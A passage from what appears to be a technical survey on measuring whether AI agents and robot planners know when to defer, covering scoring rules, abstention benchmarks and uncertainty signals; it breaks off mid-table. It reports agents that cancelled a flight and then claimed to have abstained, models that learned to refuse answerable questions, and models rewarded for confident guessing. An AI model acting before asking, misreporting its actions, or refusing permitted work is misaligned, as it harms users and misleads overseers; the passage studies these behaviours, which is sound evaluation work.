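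The original planner pays 1.4 despite being overconfident, because it happens to put only three tasks above 0.96. A tester who lowered the cut to 0.935 after seeing the results would get the cost down to 0.8 without any rescaling. (Conformal methods choose the cut from labelled examples in a more disciplined way.)

Ravikumar gives a general version of the rule. If R is the reward for each outcome, the threshold is (R for abstaining − R for a wrong answer) / (R for a right answer − R for a wrong answer). Scores with the same threshold always rank agents in the same order, even if their rewards differ, so a tester who is unsure which rewards to use can try every threshold from 0 upwards and see where the ranking changes.

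If a helper's advice leads to failure with probability q, the expected loss from asking is c + qL, and the threshold falls to 1 − q − c/L. If the helper is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.91. But q has to be the helper's error rate on the tasks the agent asks about, which may be well above the usual rate. For example, a robot may ask about a new floor coating that the helper has never seen either, and the helper is then more likely to be wrong.

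Irreversible harm, by contrast, raises the confidence an agent should need before acting without asking. Suppose one failure in twenty starts a fire that costs an extra 10,000. The average cost of a failure rises from 50 to 550, and with a reliable helper the threshold rises to about 0.996. Checking that an agent is that reliable would take roughly 825 tasks without a failure (for 95% confidence), so for such tasks a fixed rule to ask is easier to defend than any confidence score. If the helper is wrong 5% of the time, asking costs 29.5 on average, and leaving the soup cold may be the cheapest option.

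A deferral must also come before the harm, so a robot that starts the microwave and then asks about the bowl should get no credit for asking. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested software agents on 263 pairs of simulated tasks, where the agent should act on one task and hold back on the other. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then claimed to have abstained. A judge who read only the reply would have passed most of these runs, so Liu and colleagues also checked the log of what the agent did.

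### What a deferral rate leaves out

The share of tasks on which an agent defers is easy to measure but shows little by itself. A planner that defers on the last four of the ten tasks avoids both of the failures. A planner that defers on four tasks at random has the same deferral rate but still fails an average of 1.2 of the other six.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. One model chose to solve 82.4% of a set of maths problems itself, almost exactly the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, because it kept some problems it couldn't solve and handed off some it could. A version trained by reinforcement learning made the right decision on 87.8% of the problems.

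The wording of a prompt can also change how often an agent abstains without improving its judgment. Moon told models to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right, and they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them abstain more, but their abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow a threshold better.

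Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring their tasks in pairs, as with the minimal video pairs, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. But this score can hide differences that matter for a robot near a stove, where wrongly acting and wrongly refusing carry different risks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.5% and 59.4% of the pairs right. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back on 65.4% of the others, while Claude did so on 76.5% and 79.0%.

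Precision and recall measure unneeded and missed deferrals separately, but they depend on which tasks are in the test. Precision is the share of deferrals that were warranted, and recall is the share of tasks needing a deferral that got one. Suppose an agent defers on 80% of the tasks it can't do and 10% of those it can. In a test with 100 of each, 80 of its 90 deferrals are warranted, a precision of 89%. In a home where only 50 tasks in 1,000 are beyond it, it makes 40 warranted deferrals and 95 unneeded ones, a precision of 30%. Most of its deferrals would then be a nuisance, even though it still defers at the same rate on each kind of task.

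Recall stays at 80% in both places, but it changes with the mix of gaps in the test. Wu and colleagues' best model declined questions with missing information far more often than those with an ambiguous reference. At those rates, a test with nine missing-information questions for every ambiguous one would give a recall of about 78%, and the reverse mix would give about 13%.

Selective risk has the same weakness. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) used labelled questions to set a threshold so that errors among accepted answers would stay below a limit. When the mix of questions changed, errors exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

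### Comparing agents at equal coverage

Some agents use a separate rule that makes them defer when a confidence score falls below a threshold. Others learn in training to say "I don't know". The two approaches are hard to compare because a tester can move the threshold but usually can't adjust how often the trained model answers.

Zhang and colleagues describe one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of all questions, the first answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining when it would be wrong, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

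Their solution is to note the coverage of the trained model, set the threshold so that the other agent takes on the same share, and compare the error rates. They also split the error rate at coverage c into parts:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the error rate before any abstaining, and G_dis is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. In the ten-task example, r₀ is 0.2. If the planner acts on the top six, c is 0.6, G_ans is 0, and G_dis is 0.5 because two of the four withheld tasks would have failed. The formula gives 0.333 − 0 − 0.333 = 0, which matches the table.

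Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL, which trains a model with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, with a good confidence threshold on the untrained model. On factual questions, TruthRL had an average error rate of 26.93%, against 31.29% for the threshold at the same coverage. About 84% of the withheld answers would have been wrong with either method, so TruthRL did better because it answered more questions correctly, not because it was better at choosing which answers to withhold. Training a model only for accuracy and then putting a threshold on a confidence score gave an error rate of 26.04%.

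When abstention training reduces a model's errors, the reason may mostly be that the model learned more facts. Using a confidence threshold also lets the owner make the model more cautious around a stove than around a laundry basket. Zhang and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, so we don't yet know whether the same holds for planners.

### Credit for "I don't know"

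Most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a large part of why models keep making things up, since developers tune and select models by such scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which develops the argument in *Nature*, gives the example of a test of short factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

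Benchmarks for agents have the same flaw. *Designing for Doubt* notes that one of them grades database tasks by comparing the final state of the tables with the correct one. An agent that guesses a record number correctly scores as well as one that checked it first. If the benchmark limits the number of steps, an agent that uses some of them for checking may even score lower.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t, which is Chow's rule again. A credit of 0.75 for abstaining creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for each error when abstaining scores 0.

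One study tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer judging it by leaderboard scores would drop it. With the scoring rule stated and a penalty of 1 for each error, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four frontier models in the study scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

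Moon writes an agent's gain over always abstaining as coverage × (accuracy − t), where accuracy is measured on the questions the agent answers and t is the threshold. An agent whose accuracy is below t therefore scores worse than one that never answers. Ravikumar rescored eight models from 2024 on the same test and found that never answering beats all of them at a threshold of 0.5. Ravikumar accepts this ranking as correct for that penalty for errors, but calls it useless as a measure of ability.

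Developers who train on such scores run into worse problems. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model trained without a penalty for refusing answerable questions became the best at declining unanswerable ones, but its accuracy on the answerable ones dropped sharply. A penalty for needless refusals restored much of it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model that could solve about 70% of a set of school maths problems. When the reward for "I don't know" was too high relative to the reward for a right answer, the model answered at most a fifth of the problems, declining many it could have solved. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of collapse. Declining a question earns zero whatever the model might have answered, so once the model declines nearly everything, the reward gives it almost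 no incentive to start answering again.

The objection is good evidence against giving credit for "I don't know" carelessly, but much weaker evidence against giving any credit at all. Scoring "I don't know" the same as a mistake also assigns it a value, and for a robot that value is plainly wrong. The usual training rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a mistake are better but still arbitrary. *TIAR* (2026) points out that they fix the confidence threshold at 0.5, so a robot that followed them would act on a task with a 60% chance of success. If a wrong action carries a loss of 50 and asking for help a loss of 2, the robot would lose 20 on average by acting when it could have lost only 2 by asking.

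Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask for something. Nobody tells a household robot how bad a broken plate is compared with an interruption. A tester has to choose those weights, and can discourage the agent from deferring too often by including plenty of tasks it can do and penalizing needless questions. If the tester publishes results across a range of thresholds, as Ravikumar suggests, the owner of a robot that handles boiling water can choose a different agent from the owner of one that folds towels.

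## Building test tasks on which the agent ought to defer

Scores for deferring mean little unless the tester knows which tasks the agent should have deferred on. A tester can collect questions that a particular agent keeps getting wrong, or can remove something a task requires so that nobody could do it, however much physics they knew. Benchmark builders tend to use the second method because the same test then works for every agent.

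Suppose a tester wants to test whether a planner detects that it lacks information about a pot's weight. They write one task in which a label on the pot reads 4 kg and the gripper can lift 5 kg, and another that is identical except that the label faces the wall. They make sure that nothing else in the second scene reveals the weight, and that a reader who sees only the wording can't tell the two tasks apart. They also need a rule for classifying the planner's reply as a deferral or an answer, and they should compare the results with people's classifications. Builders of published benchmarks have made mistakes at every one of these steps.

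### Choosing what is missing

An agent's score depends largely on which kind of gap the test tasks contain. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) present RoboAbstention, a set of 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. They took 250 photographs from each of five robot datasets and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the objects in each photograph, with their size and state, as well as some everyday objects that were absent. They then applied fixed rules to the lists to find problems, such as two similar bowls, a monitor that is already off, or a keyboard next to a much smaller cup. Finally, they used templates to turn each problem into an instruction, such as "Put the keyboard inside the cup".

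Most of the construction follows fixed rules, so anyone can trace an instruction back to the reason for deferring. But Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that if Claude misjudged an object's size, the label is wrong too.

They tested six models without telling them that declining was acceptable. Here are the best of the six, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4.

| Reason to defer | Instructions | Gemini 2.5 Flash deferred | GPT-5.4 deferred |
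|---|---|---|---|
| The object is not there | 1,250 | 75.2% | 10.4% |
| Unclear what or where ("Move that over there") | 1,246 | 20.5% | 19.3% |
| The robot lacks a sense or skill | 1,067 | 44.8% | 8.5% |
| Things are already as requested | 957 | 28.5% | 3.6% |
| The instruction contradicts itself | 837 | 36.3% | 29.0% |
| Several objects match | 420 | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| A matter of taste | 242 | 31.8% | 16.9% |
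| Physically impossible | 50 | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| All | 6,069 | 39.0% | 12.9% |

Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, deferred on only 16.5%. Newer models have replaced most of the six, so these rates may no longer hold.

Only 50 of the instructions, fewer than 1%, are physically impossible, and all 50 involve an object too big for its container. None depends on heat, glue or how much weight a shelf can hold. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had deferred on all 50 instead of 13, its overall score would have risen only from 39.0% to 39.6%. Fifty items are also too few to measure the deferral rate precisely, since 13 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 40%.

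Nearly a third of the instructions depend on what the user wants, but some of those hardly require the robot to ask. For example, one template produces "pick up the red bowl" for a scene with two red bowls. Most people would pick up either one, and a sensible robot would do the same.

AbstainEQA, Wu and colleagues' benchmark of questions about indoor videos, spreads its items more evenly across its five reasons for declining to answer and includes a human baseline.

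| Reason to decline | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 86.30% | 51.90% | 99.10% |
| The answer requires physical action | 60.90% | 25.07% | 98.74% |
| A false premise | 39.71% | 13.24% | 94.19% |
| A matter of taste | 15.12% | 13.37% | 75.23% |
| An ambiguous reference | 4.40% | 3.66% | 88.55% |
| Overall | 42.79% | 22.19% | 91.17% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025. People declined only three quarters of the questions of taste, presumably because many people are willing to say whether a painting is beautiful. It's hard to call an answer wrong when a quarter of people would give one. The problem with the physical-action row is that the right response depends on what the agent can do. One of its questions is "What is inside the box in the center of the living room?" An agent that can only watch a video should decline, but a robot with an arm should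 open the box.

### Matched videos

RoboAbstention contains no instructions that the robot should carry out, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. A fairer test would pair "Put the keyboard inside the cup" with "Put the pen inside the cup" for the same photograph.

TRAPSBench consists of 1,404 such pairs, which Pramono and colleagues made with the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each pair contains a control item, which has a definite answer, and a void item, which doesn't.

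In 202 pairs, the control video shows a ball, a pendulum or a row of dominoes in full view, and the void video adds an opaque wall that hides the outcome. Another 500 pairs use chaotic scenes, such as tumbling dice or a ball landing on a seesaw. In these pairs, the control video runs to the end and the void video stops before the outcome. Both videos in a pair come with the same question.

The remaining 702 pairs keep the control video and change the question so that it has no answer. For the hidden-outcome scenes, the new question asks about a detail that nobody could see even in the full video. For the chaotic scenes, the new question contains a mistake that a reader can spot without the video, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

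Pramono and colleagues told each model that it was the physical reasoning module of a robot and asked for a brief analysis and a final answer. In the standard version, they didn't say that the model could decline to answer, so it had to volunteer that it couldn't tell. They also tried versions with an explicit hint, which raised the scores. Three language models then read each reply and voted on whether the model had abstained.

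### A score for both halves

To combine the results, Pramono and colleagues define the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score, or PECS:

PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention)

Accuracy is the share of control items the model answers correctly. Abstention recall is the share of void items on which it abstains, and false abstention is the share of control items on which it abstains. A model that always answers has an abstention recall of 0 and scores 0. A model that always abstains has an accuracy of 0. If a model abstains at random, the two abstention rates are equal and cancel out.

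GPT-5 Pro, for example, answered 72% of the control items correctly and abstained on 18% of the void items and 0.7% of the control items. Its PECS from these overall rates is 0.72 × (0.18 − 0.007), or about 0.125. The published score is slightly higher, at 0.126, because Pramono and colleagues calculate PECS separately for the four groups of pairs and then average the results. The difference is larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would score about 0.304 from its overall rates but has a published score of 0.292.

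| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall | False abstention | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% | 1.5% | 0.292 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 70% | 38% | 1.4% | 0.246 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 30% | 1.5% | 0.199 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% | 0.7% | 0.126 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.018 |

The score of 0.292, out of a possible 1, is the best that any of the sixteen models achieved without a hint. The GPT and Gemini models on the list are at least a generation old. Almost none of them abstained when they should have answered, so they lost most of their points by answering when the video didn't show the outcome.

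PECS counts every abstention on a control item as a mistake, even if the model couldn't have answered, and this flaw matters when testing physical knowledge. On the dice videos, models named the right one of six colours only 25.5% of the time on average, where guessing gives 16.7%. After correcting for guessing, they could answer about 11% of the items. A model that said it couldn't make out the top of a die would usually have been correct, but its score would have fallen. A tester can avoid this by first finding which control items the agent can do and counting false deferrals only on those.

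PECS also uses group averages, so it doesn't show whether a model gets both items in a pair right. Suppose a model answers half the control items correctly, abstains on half the void items and never abstains on a control item. Its PECS is 0.25, but it may have gotten both items right in half of the pairs or in none. Counting the pairs in which a model gets both items right, as Liu and colleagues do for software agents, distinguishes these cases.

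### Gaps in the picture and gaps in the wording

Pramono and colleagues report that models detect an unanswerable question about four times as readily as missing visual evidence. If that is right, tests made of unanswerable questions will overstate how well a robot detects when it should defer, because the information a robot lacks is mostly visual.

The direction of the gap is probably right, but its size is doubtful because the figure comes from an early version of the benchmark, whose faults the team later corrected. They reran the hidden-outcome scenes with both kinds of void item, which allows a cleaner comparison. On average, the sixteen models abstained on 14% of the hidden outcomes and 29% of the unanswerable questions about the same scenes, so the gap is closer to a factor of two. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained slightly more often on the hidden outcomes (44.1%) than on the unanswerable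 questions (40.8%).

For the chaotic scenes, GPT-5 Pro originally abstained on 0.4% of the interrupted videos and 23.8% of the unanswerable questions. However, a question about the weight of a colour is obviously nonsense, while it takes some thought to see that nobody could predict what a seesaw will do from an interrupted clip. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of where the reason to abstain lies from the effect of how obvious it is. After the corrections, GPT-5 Pro abstained on 12.4% of the interrupted videos, though OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two runs.

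How obvious the gap is seems to matter within the videos too. In the early version, models abstained 41.4% of the time when asked which of two balls came out of a tunnel first, but never when asked whether a block would slide off a surface. Pramono and colleagues suggest that a visible tunnel or wall makes models doubt, while a yes-or-no question about a familiar event leads them to guess. A tester who wants to measure how well an agent notices gaps should therefore include some that nothing in the scene signals, such as the pot with its label to the wall.

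### Checking that the question has no answer

An item that looks unanswerable may have an answer, or the item paired with it may have the wrong answer. After a conference had accepted their paper, Pramono and colleagues checked all 226 of their original hidden-outcome pairs by hand. They removed 24 and corrected 22 more, so about one pair in five had been faulty. Some questions didn't match the video, and the 226 pairs shared only 147 different control clips. When the team reran the models on the corrected set, Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Qwen3-VL Instruct at the top of the ranking. The simulator had computed the physics correctly, but people had made mistakes in matching questions, answers and clips, so every item still needs to be checked even when a simulator is used.

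A simulator allows a stricter check. The tester keeps everything visible in the void clip fixed, varies what the clip leaves open (such as the ball's exact starting point or the shape of the floor behind the wall), and runs the scene 100 times. If the ball goes left 52 times and right 48 times, nobody could know the outcome. If it goes left 97 times, "left" is a good answer because its chance of being right is above the 0.96 threshold from the household example, so the item belongs among the tasks the agent ought to do.

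For real scenes, people have to check whether each question can be answered. When Wu and colleagues surveyed what people ask robots, two annotators independently tried to answer each question from the video. They labelled a question unanswerable if both decided that the video did not answer it, and a senior annotator resolved disagreements. For the benchmark, the annotators also marked the frames that showed why the agent should decline, and two others reviewed each item. The whole project took 460 hours of human work.

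Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VLN-NF*, automate much of this for one kind of gap, in which an object isn't where the user thinks it is. (They cite a study in which people misremembered where something was about one time in seven.) They started from ordinary instructions to find an object in a room of a scanned building. A language model replaced the object in each instruction with a plausible one that wasn't on the room's list of objects, and an object detector searched every view of the room for it. If the detector found the new object, the language model chose another. This gave 3,314 pairs, each with one instruction the agent can carry out and one it can't. People checked 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2% of those.

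The agent has to work harder here than in the other tests, because it can't tell from the doorway that a plate is missing. It must reach the right room and look around before it reports "not found". Su and colleagues give no credit unless the agent reaches the room and gives the correct verdict. They then multiply the score by the share of the room's objects that the agent has seen, and reduce it further if the search was much shorter or longer than a reference route. This stops agents from earning points by giving up at the door. An agent that correctly reports "not found" after covering half the route and seeing half the objects gets 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of the credit.

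The best system scored 6.1 out of 100, a trained navigation model scored 4.2, and two agents built on older language models scored 1.0 and 1.5. The scores may be low largely because the agents had trouble finding the room, so a tester can't tell much from the totals about whether the agents know when to stop looking. A better test of deferral would start the agent inside the room, or report the verdicts separately for the runs that reached it.

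### Wording that gives the answer away

In AbstainEQA, every question that the agent should decline is paired with an answerable one that is worded differently. Wu and colleagues trained a simple program to tell the two kinds apart by their wording alone. It was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "who" were strong clues, since a video of an empty room seldom shows who put the vase on the table.

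The models in the table above hadn't trained on these questions, so the clues probably did little for their scores. But an agent that has trained on them can do well without any visual input. One that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned did just as well without the videos.

The remedy is to ask the same question in two scenes. "What is on the white cabinet?" can be answered in a room with one white cabinet but not in a room with three, so a program given only the words will do no better than chance at telling whether the question has an answer. Pramono and colleagues do this in half of their pairs.

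Videos can also reveal whether the agent should abstain. In the chaotic scenes of TRAPSBench, the control video always shows the outcome and the void video always stops before it. A model could therefore abstain on every void item just by declining whenever a clip ends early, which requires no understanding of why dice are unpredictable. Pramono and colleagues point out that an interrupted video of a predictable scene still has an answer, and such videos would make good extra controls. For example, if a ball is rolling down a plain ramp and the clip ends just before the bottom, the agent should say where the ball will go. Some control videos could also include a wall that hides nothing important.

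### Telling a deferral from an answer

Most of these benchmarks use a language model to judge whether a reply counts as a deferral. Yeke and colleagues had four people label 200 replies and chose the judge that agreed with them best, GPT-5.4 Mini, which matched their final labels 97.5% of the time. That is good evidence that the judge applies the rule for deferral the way people do, but it doesn't show that the rule is right for robots.

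Among GPT-5.4's failures, Yeke and colleagues found 188 replies in which the model planned to learn about an object through a physical test, such as squeezing or lifting it. They count these as failures because their imaginary robot has only a camera and a gripper, with no sense of touch. Such a robot can't carry out a plan to feel how heavy something is, but its camera can show whether a sponge gives way when the gripper closes. Many real robots can also measure force, and a careful agent controlling one of them should squeeze the object. If all 188 replies belong to the category of missing senses and skills, counting them as deferrals would raise GPT-5.4's deferral rate in that category from 8.5% to about 26%.

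The judge's instructions are also inconsistent about plans that put a check before the risky step. If the robot doesn't see a mug and proposes to scan the area for it, the reply counts as abstaining. If it proposes to check a cup's temperature and pick the cup up only if it is cool, the reply counts as acting.

A program can compare the plan with the scene without a judge, but it has blind spots too. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave language models household tasks with written lists of the objects in the scene, and made the task and the list disagree in 2,574 cases. They mentioned an object that wasn't in the scene, removed one that the task needed, renamed objects with synonyms, or replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one. They counted how many of the objects in each plan were missing from the scene. In one of their two simulated environments, the share of missing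 objects in GPT-4o's plans rose from 1.0% with the original tasks to 36.8% with an unrelated scene. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025.

This count misses some bad plans. When a model had to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had only a shower, it planned to turn on the shower, and the plan passed because it contained no invented object. The count also flags some harmless plans, because it treats "bucket" as an invented object when the list has "pail". Chakraborty and colleagues recognise both problems. The judge in RoboAbstention might give the shower plan credit, since its instructions treat doing something else instead of the task as abstaining.

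Agreement between judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people. All three judges in TRAPSBench agreed on at least 88% of replies in every group, but Pramono and colleagues compared their verdicts on abstention only with one another. In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked whether a ball would end up in the left bin, the right bin or somewhere else, and replied that it would enter neither. Pramono and colleagues present this reply as proper hesitation, but it is a prediction that the ball will end up somewhere else. Such errors are probably rare, because the judges found almost no abstentions in the matching control videos, where "neither" was sometimes the correct answer.

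The judge in AbstainEQA agreed with people on 92% of replies but missed 15% of the real abstentions, so the recall figures for models are likely to be a few points too low. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 1.04% of the questions it should have declined, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 deferred on 59.4% of the instructions about absent objects in RoboAbstention. The tests and models differ, but the 1.04% score looks strange enough that a tester should read the replies before trusting it.

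For a robot, recording what the agent did is safer than forcing every reply into "acted" or "abstained". The tester can note whether the agent mentioned the missing fact, whether it declined, asked or proposed a measurement, and whether it waited for the result before doing anything risky. A plan to squeeze an avocado and bring it only if it is soft then counts as a warranted deferral, provided the robot can carry out the test, but a plan to squeeze it and bring it regardless of the result does not.

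### Missing evidence and missing knowledge

The tasks in all five benchmarks mostly lack evidence, permission or a clear request. None of them uses an unfamiliar material or changes a physical law. Expertise in physics doesn't help anyone see behind the wall in a TRAPSBench video, and even a child would know to say that they can't see. A model does need some physics to recognise that tumbling dice are unpredictable, but it could get a perfect score without knowing that metal sparks in a microwave or noticing that it lacks this knowledge.

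Testing for missing knowledge is harder because the test items, like the labels for known and unknown questions, are valid for only one agent. The tester therefore has to start from questions that the agent being tested has reliably failed.

Each of those questions can become a matched pair if the tester supplies the missing fact in one version. Suppose a planner keeps wrongly approving bowls with a certain glaze for the microwave. The control item includes a line from the maker stating that the glaze contains metal, and the other item replaces it with a line of the same length about the glaze's colour. If the planner refuses to heat the bowl when given the fact but confidently heats it otherwise, it can use the fact but failed to detect that the fact was missing. If it heats the bowl in both cases, the error has another cause, perhaps that the planner lacks the knowledge that metal is unsafe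 in a microwave.

Test items about invented materials don't depend on what one agent learned in training, since no model can have read about those materials. In the earlier friction problem, the block slides 68 cm when the coefficient is 0.3. The tester can give the floor a coating with a made-up name and ask whether the block will pass a mark at 50 cm. In the control item, a data sheet lists the coefficient as 0.3, and the agent should answer yes. In the other item, the data sheet lists only the coating's colour and price, and the agent should ask for the coefficient or offer to slide a test block. The made-up name must appear in both items, or the agent could learn to decline whenever it sees a strange word.

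This pair tests whether the agent notices an unknown value. To test whether it notices that it might be overlooking an effect, the tester can add a third item in which the data sheet gives the coefficient at 20°C and the floor is at 60°C. An agent that has never connected friction with temperature will put 0.3 into the formula and answer yes with full confidence. The item is fair only because the agent can see both temperatures. If the tester changed the law without leaving any sign of it, even an expert would have no reason to hesitate, and a confident wrong answer wouldn't show a lack of care.

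## Signals that an agent does not know

Testers can use matched pairs to check whether an agent defers, but a robot in use needs a warning before it acts. Researchers can get such a warning from a language model in several ways, which differ in the resources and access they require and in the mistakes they miss.

Suppose a household robot is about to fill a thick glass jar with boiling water. The inside of the glass heats and expands while the outside is still cool, and the strain can crack the jar. Thick glass is more likely to crack than thin glass because heat takes longer to pass through it. Some glass, such as laboratory glass, expands much less and usually survives, but this jar is ordinary glass and will probably crack. A tester asks the robot's planner whether the jar will survive, and wants to know how far to trust the answer.

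### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. If the planner answers in one word and gives "yes" a probability of 0.90, the tester can use 0.90 as the planner's confidence. This requires no extra computation because the model already calculates these probabilities, but some companies don't let customers see them.

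For longer answers, the tester needs a rule for combining the token probabilities, and the choice of rule can change the result. Suppose one option is "It cracks", with two tokens at 0.5 each, and the other is "It survives boiling water", with four tokens at 0.7 each. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.25 for cracking and 0.24 for surviving. But multiplication penalises longer answers, so many testers take the geometric average per token instead. That gives 0.5 and 0.7, which reverses the choice. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared the two rules on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions. For Qwen-7B, a small open model, the AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones was 0.753 with multiplication and 0.555 with averaging.

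A token probability measures how likely the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the claim is true. "Yes", "Sure" and "It should be fine" split the probability of the same answer, so a planner that is certain can appear uncertain.

A simpler method is to ask the planner to state its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This can be tried with any model and adds only a few tokens, but some small models don't reliably give a number. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tried three prompts on a model called SmolVLM, and the best produced a readable number in one try out of five. A more common problem is that the number hardly varies, so it doesn't show when the planner lacks knowledge. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly full confidence more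 than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

Token probabilities are often a better signal than stated confidence when both are available. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) tested vision-language models on degraded images and found an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.80 to 0.98 for token probabilities. The gap may be narrower in stronger models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models on 10 tasks and found that stated and internal confidence tended to agree more on easier tasks and in stronger base models. Models trained to follow instructions often stated higher confidence, but they weren't reliably better calibrated.

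### Repeated answers and second passes

A tester who can see only text can ask the same question several times, with the model's randomness turned on, and count how often the answers agree. The tester first has to group the answers by meaning, usually with another language model. Suppose seven of ten replies amount to "it survives", two to "it cracks" and one to "it depends on the glass". Semantic entropy measures the spread of these groups as −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the replies. Here it is 0.80, and it would be 0 if every reply had the same meaning. A program that compared the replies word for word might find ten different answers and report 2.30, the highest possible value for ten replies.

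Ten replies take about ten times as much compute as one, and they still give only a rough estimate. A planner that gives the answer "it survives" 80% of the time will give it in all ten replies about 11% of the time. The tester should also read the small groups, because "it depends on the glass" is the most useful of the ten replies, as it identifies the property that the robot ought to check.

Another method is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. This takes one more call, and if token probabilities are available, the tester can use the probability of "true" as the confidence. The method worked well for some of the models Phalod tested on the science questions. Qwen-7B's AUROC rose to 0.886, and at an error rate of 10% the model could answer 46% of the questions, compared with 33% using multiplied token probabilities. But for two smaller models, multiplied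 probabilities gave a better trade-off between coverage and risk. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, about the same size as Qwen-7B, ranked its answers slightly worse than chance with this method.

### Probes on a model's activations

While a language model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers to predict whether the model will answer wrongly. To build one for the jar, the tester would collect questions that the planner reliably gets right and questions that it reliably gets wrong, record the activations for each, and fit the weights. For a new question with activations a, the estimated probability that the planner is wrong is σ(w·(a − μ)/s + b), where μ and s are the average and spread of each activation in the training questions, w and b are the fitted weights and offset, and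 σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

Once trained, a probe takes almost no compute to run, but it requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use one on most commercial models. Training it also requires enough labelled questions similar to those the robot will face.

Probes can find information that the model's stated confidence leaves out. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained one probe to predict how often Qwen-2.5-7B would be right and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both worked fairly well, but the directions they learned were at right angles, so the model seems to represent its accuracy and its stated confidence separately.

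This doesn't mean that the model contains the right answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the activations just before an answer predicted whether it would be correct with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for a calibrated confidence score. The model's decisions to abstain followed its confidence, and the activations contained no additional information about correctness that helped predict those decisions.

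A probe can also detect errors reliably but fail to predict which ones will affect the outcome. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted a wrong intermediate result in multi-step arithmetic problems. Their probes distinguished the corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups, but they couldn't predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). When the researchers had the models redo the corrupted step, the probes flagged errors about a third as often, without a matching gain in accuracy. Similarly, a probe might detect a wrong figure in a robot planner's notes but fail to predict whether the planner will break the jar.

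### A false belief that every signal shares

Now suppose the planner has wrongly learned that thick glass is safe with boiling water because it is strong. None of the methods would detect uncertainty, because the planner has none. The scores might look like this.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Illustrative score for "it survives" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | 0.97 |
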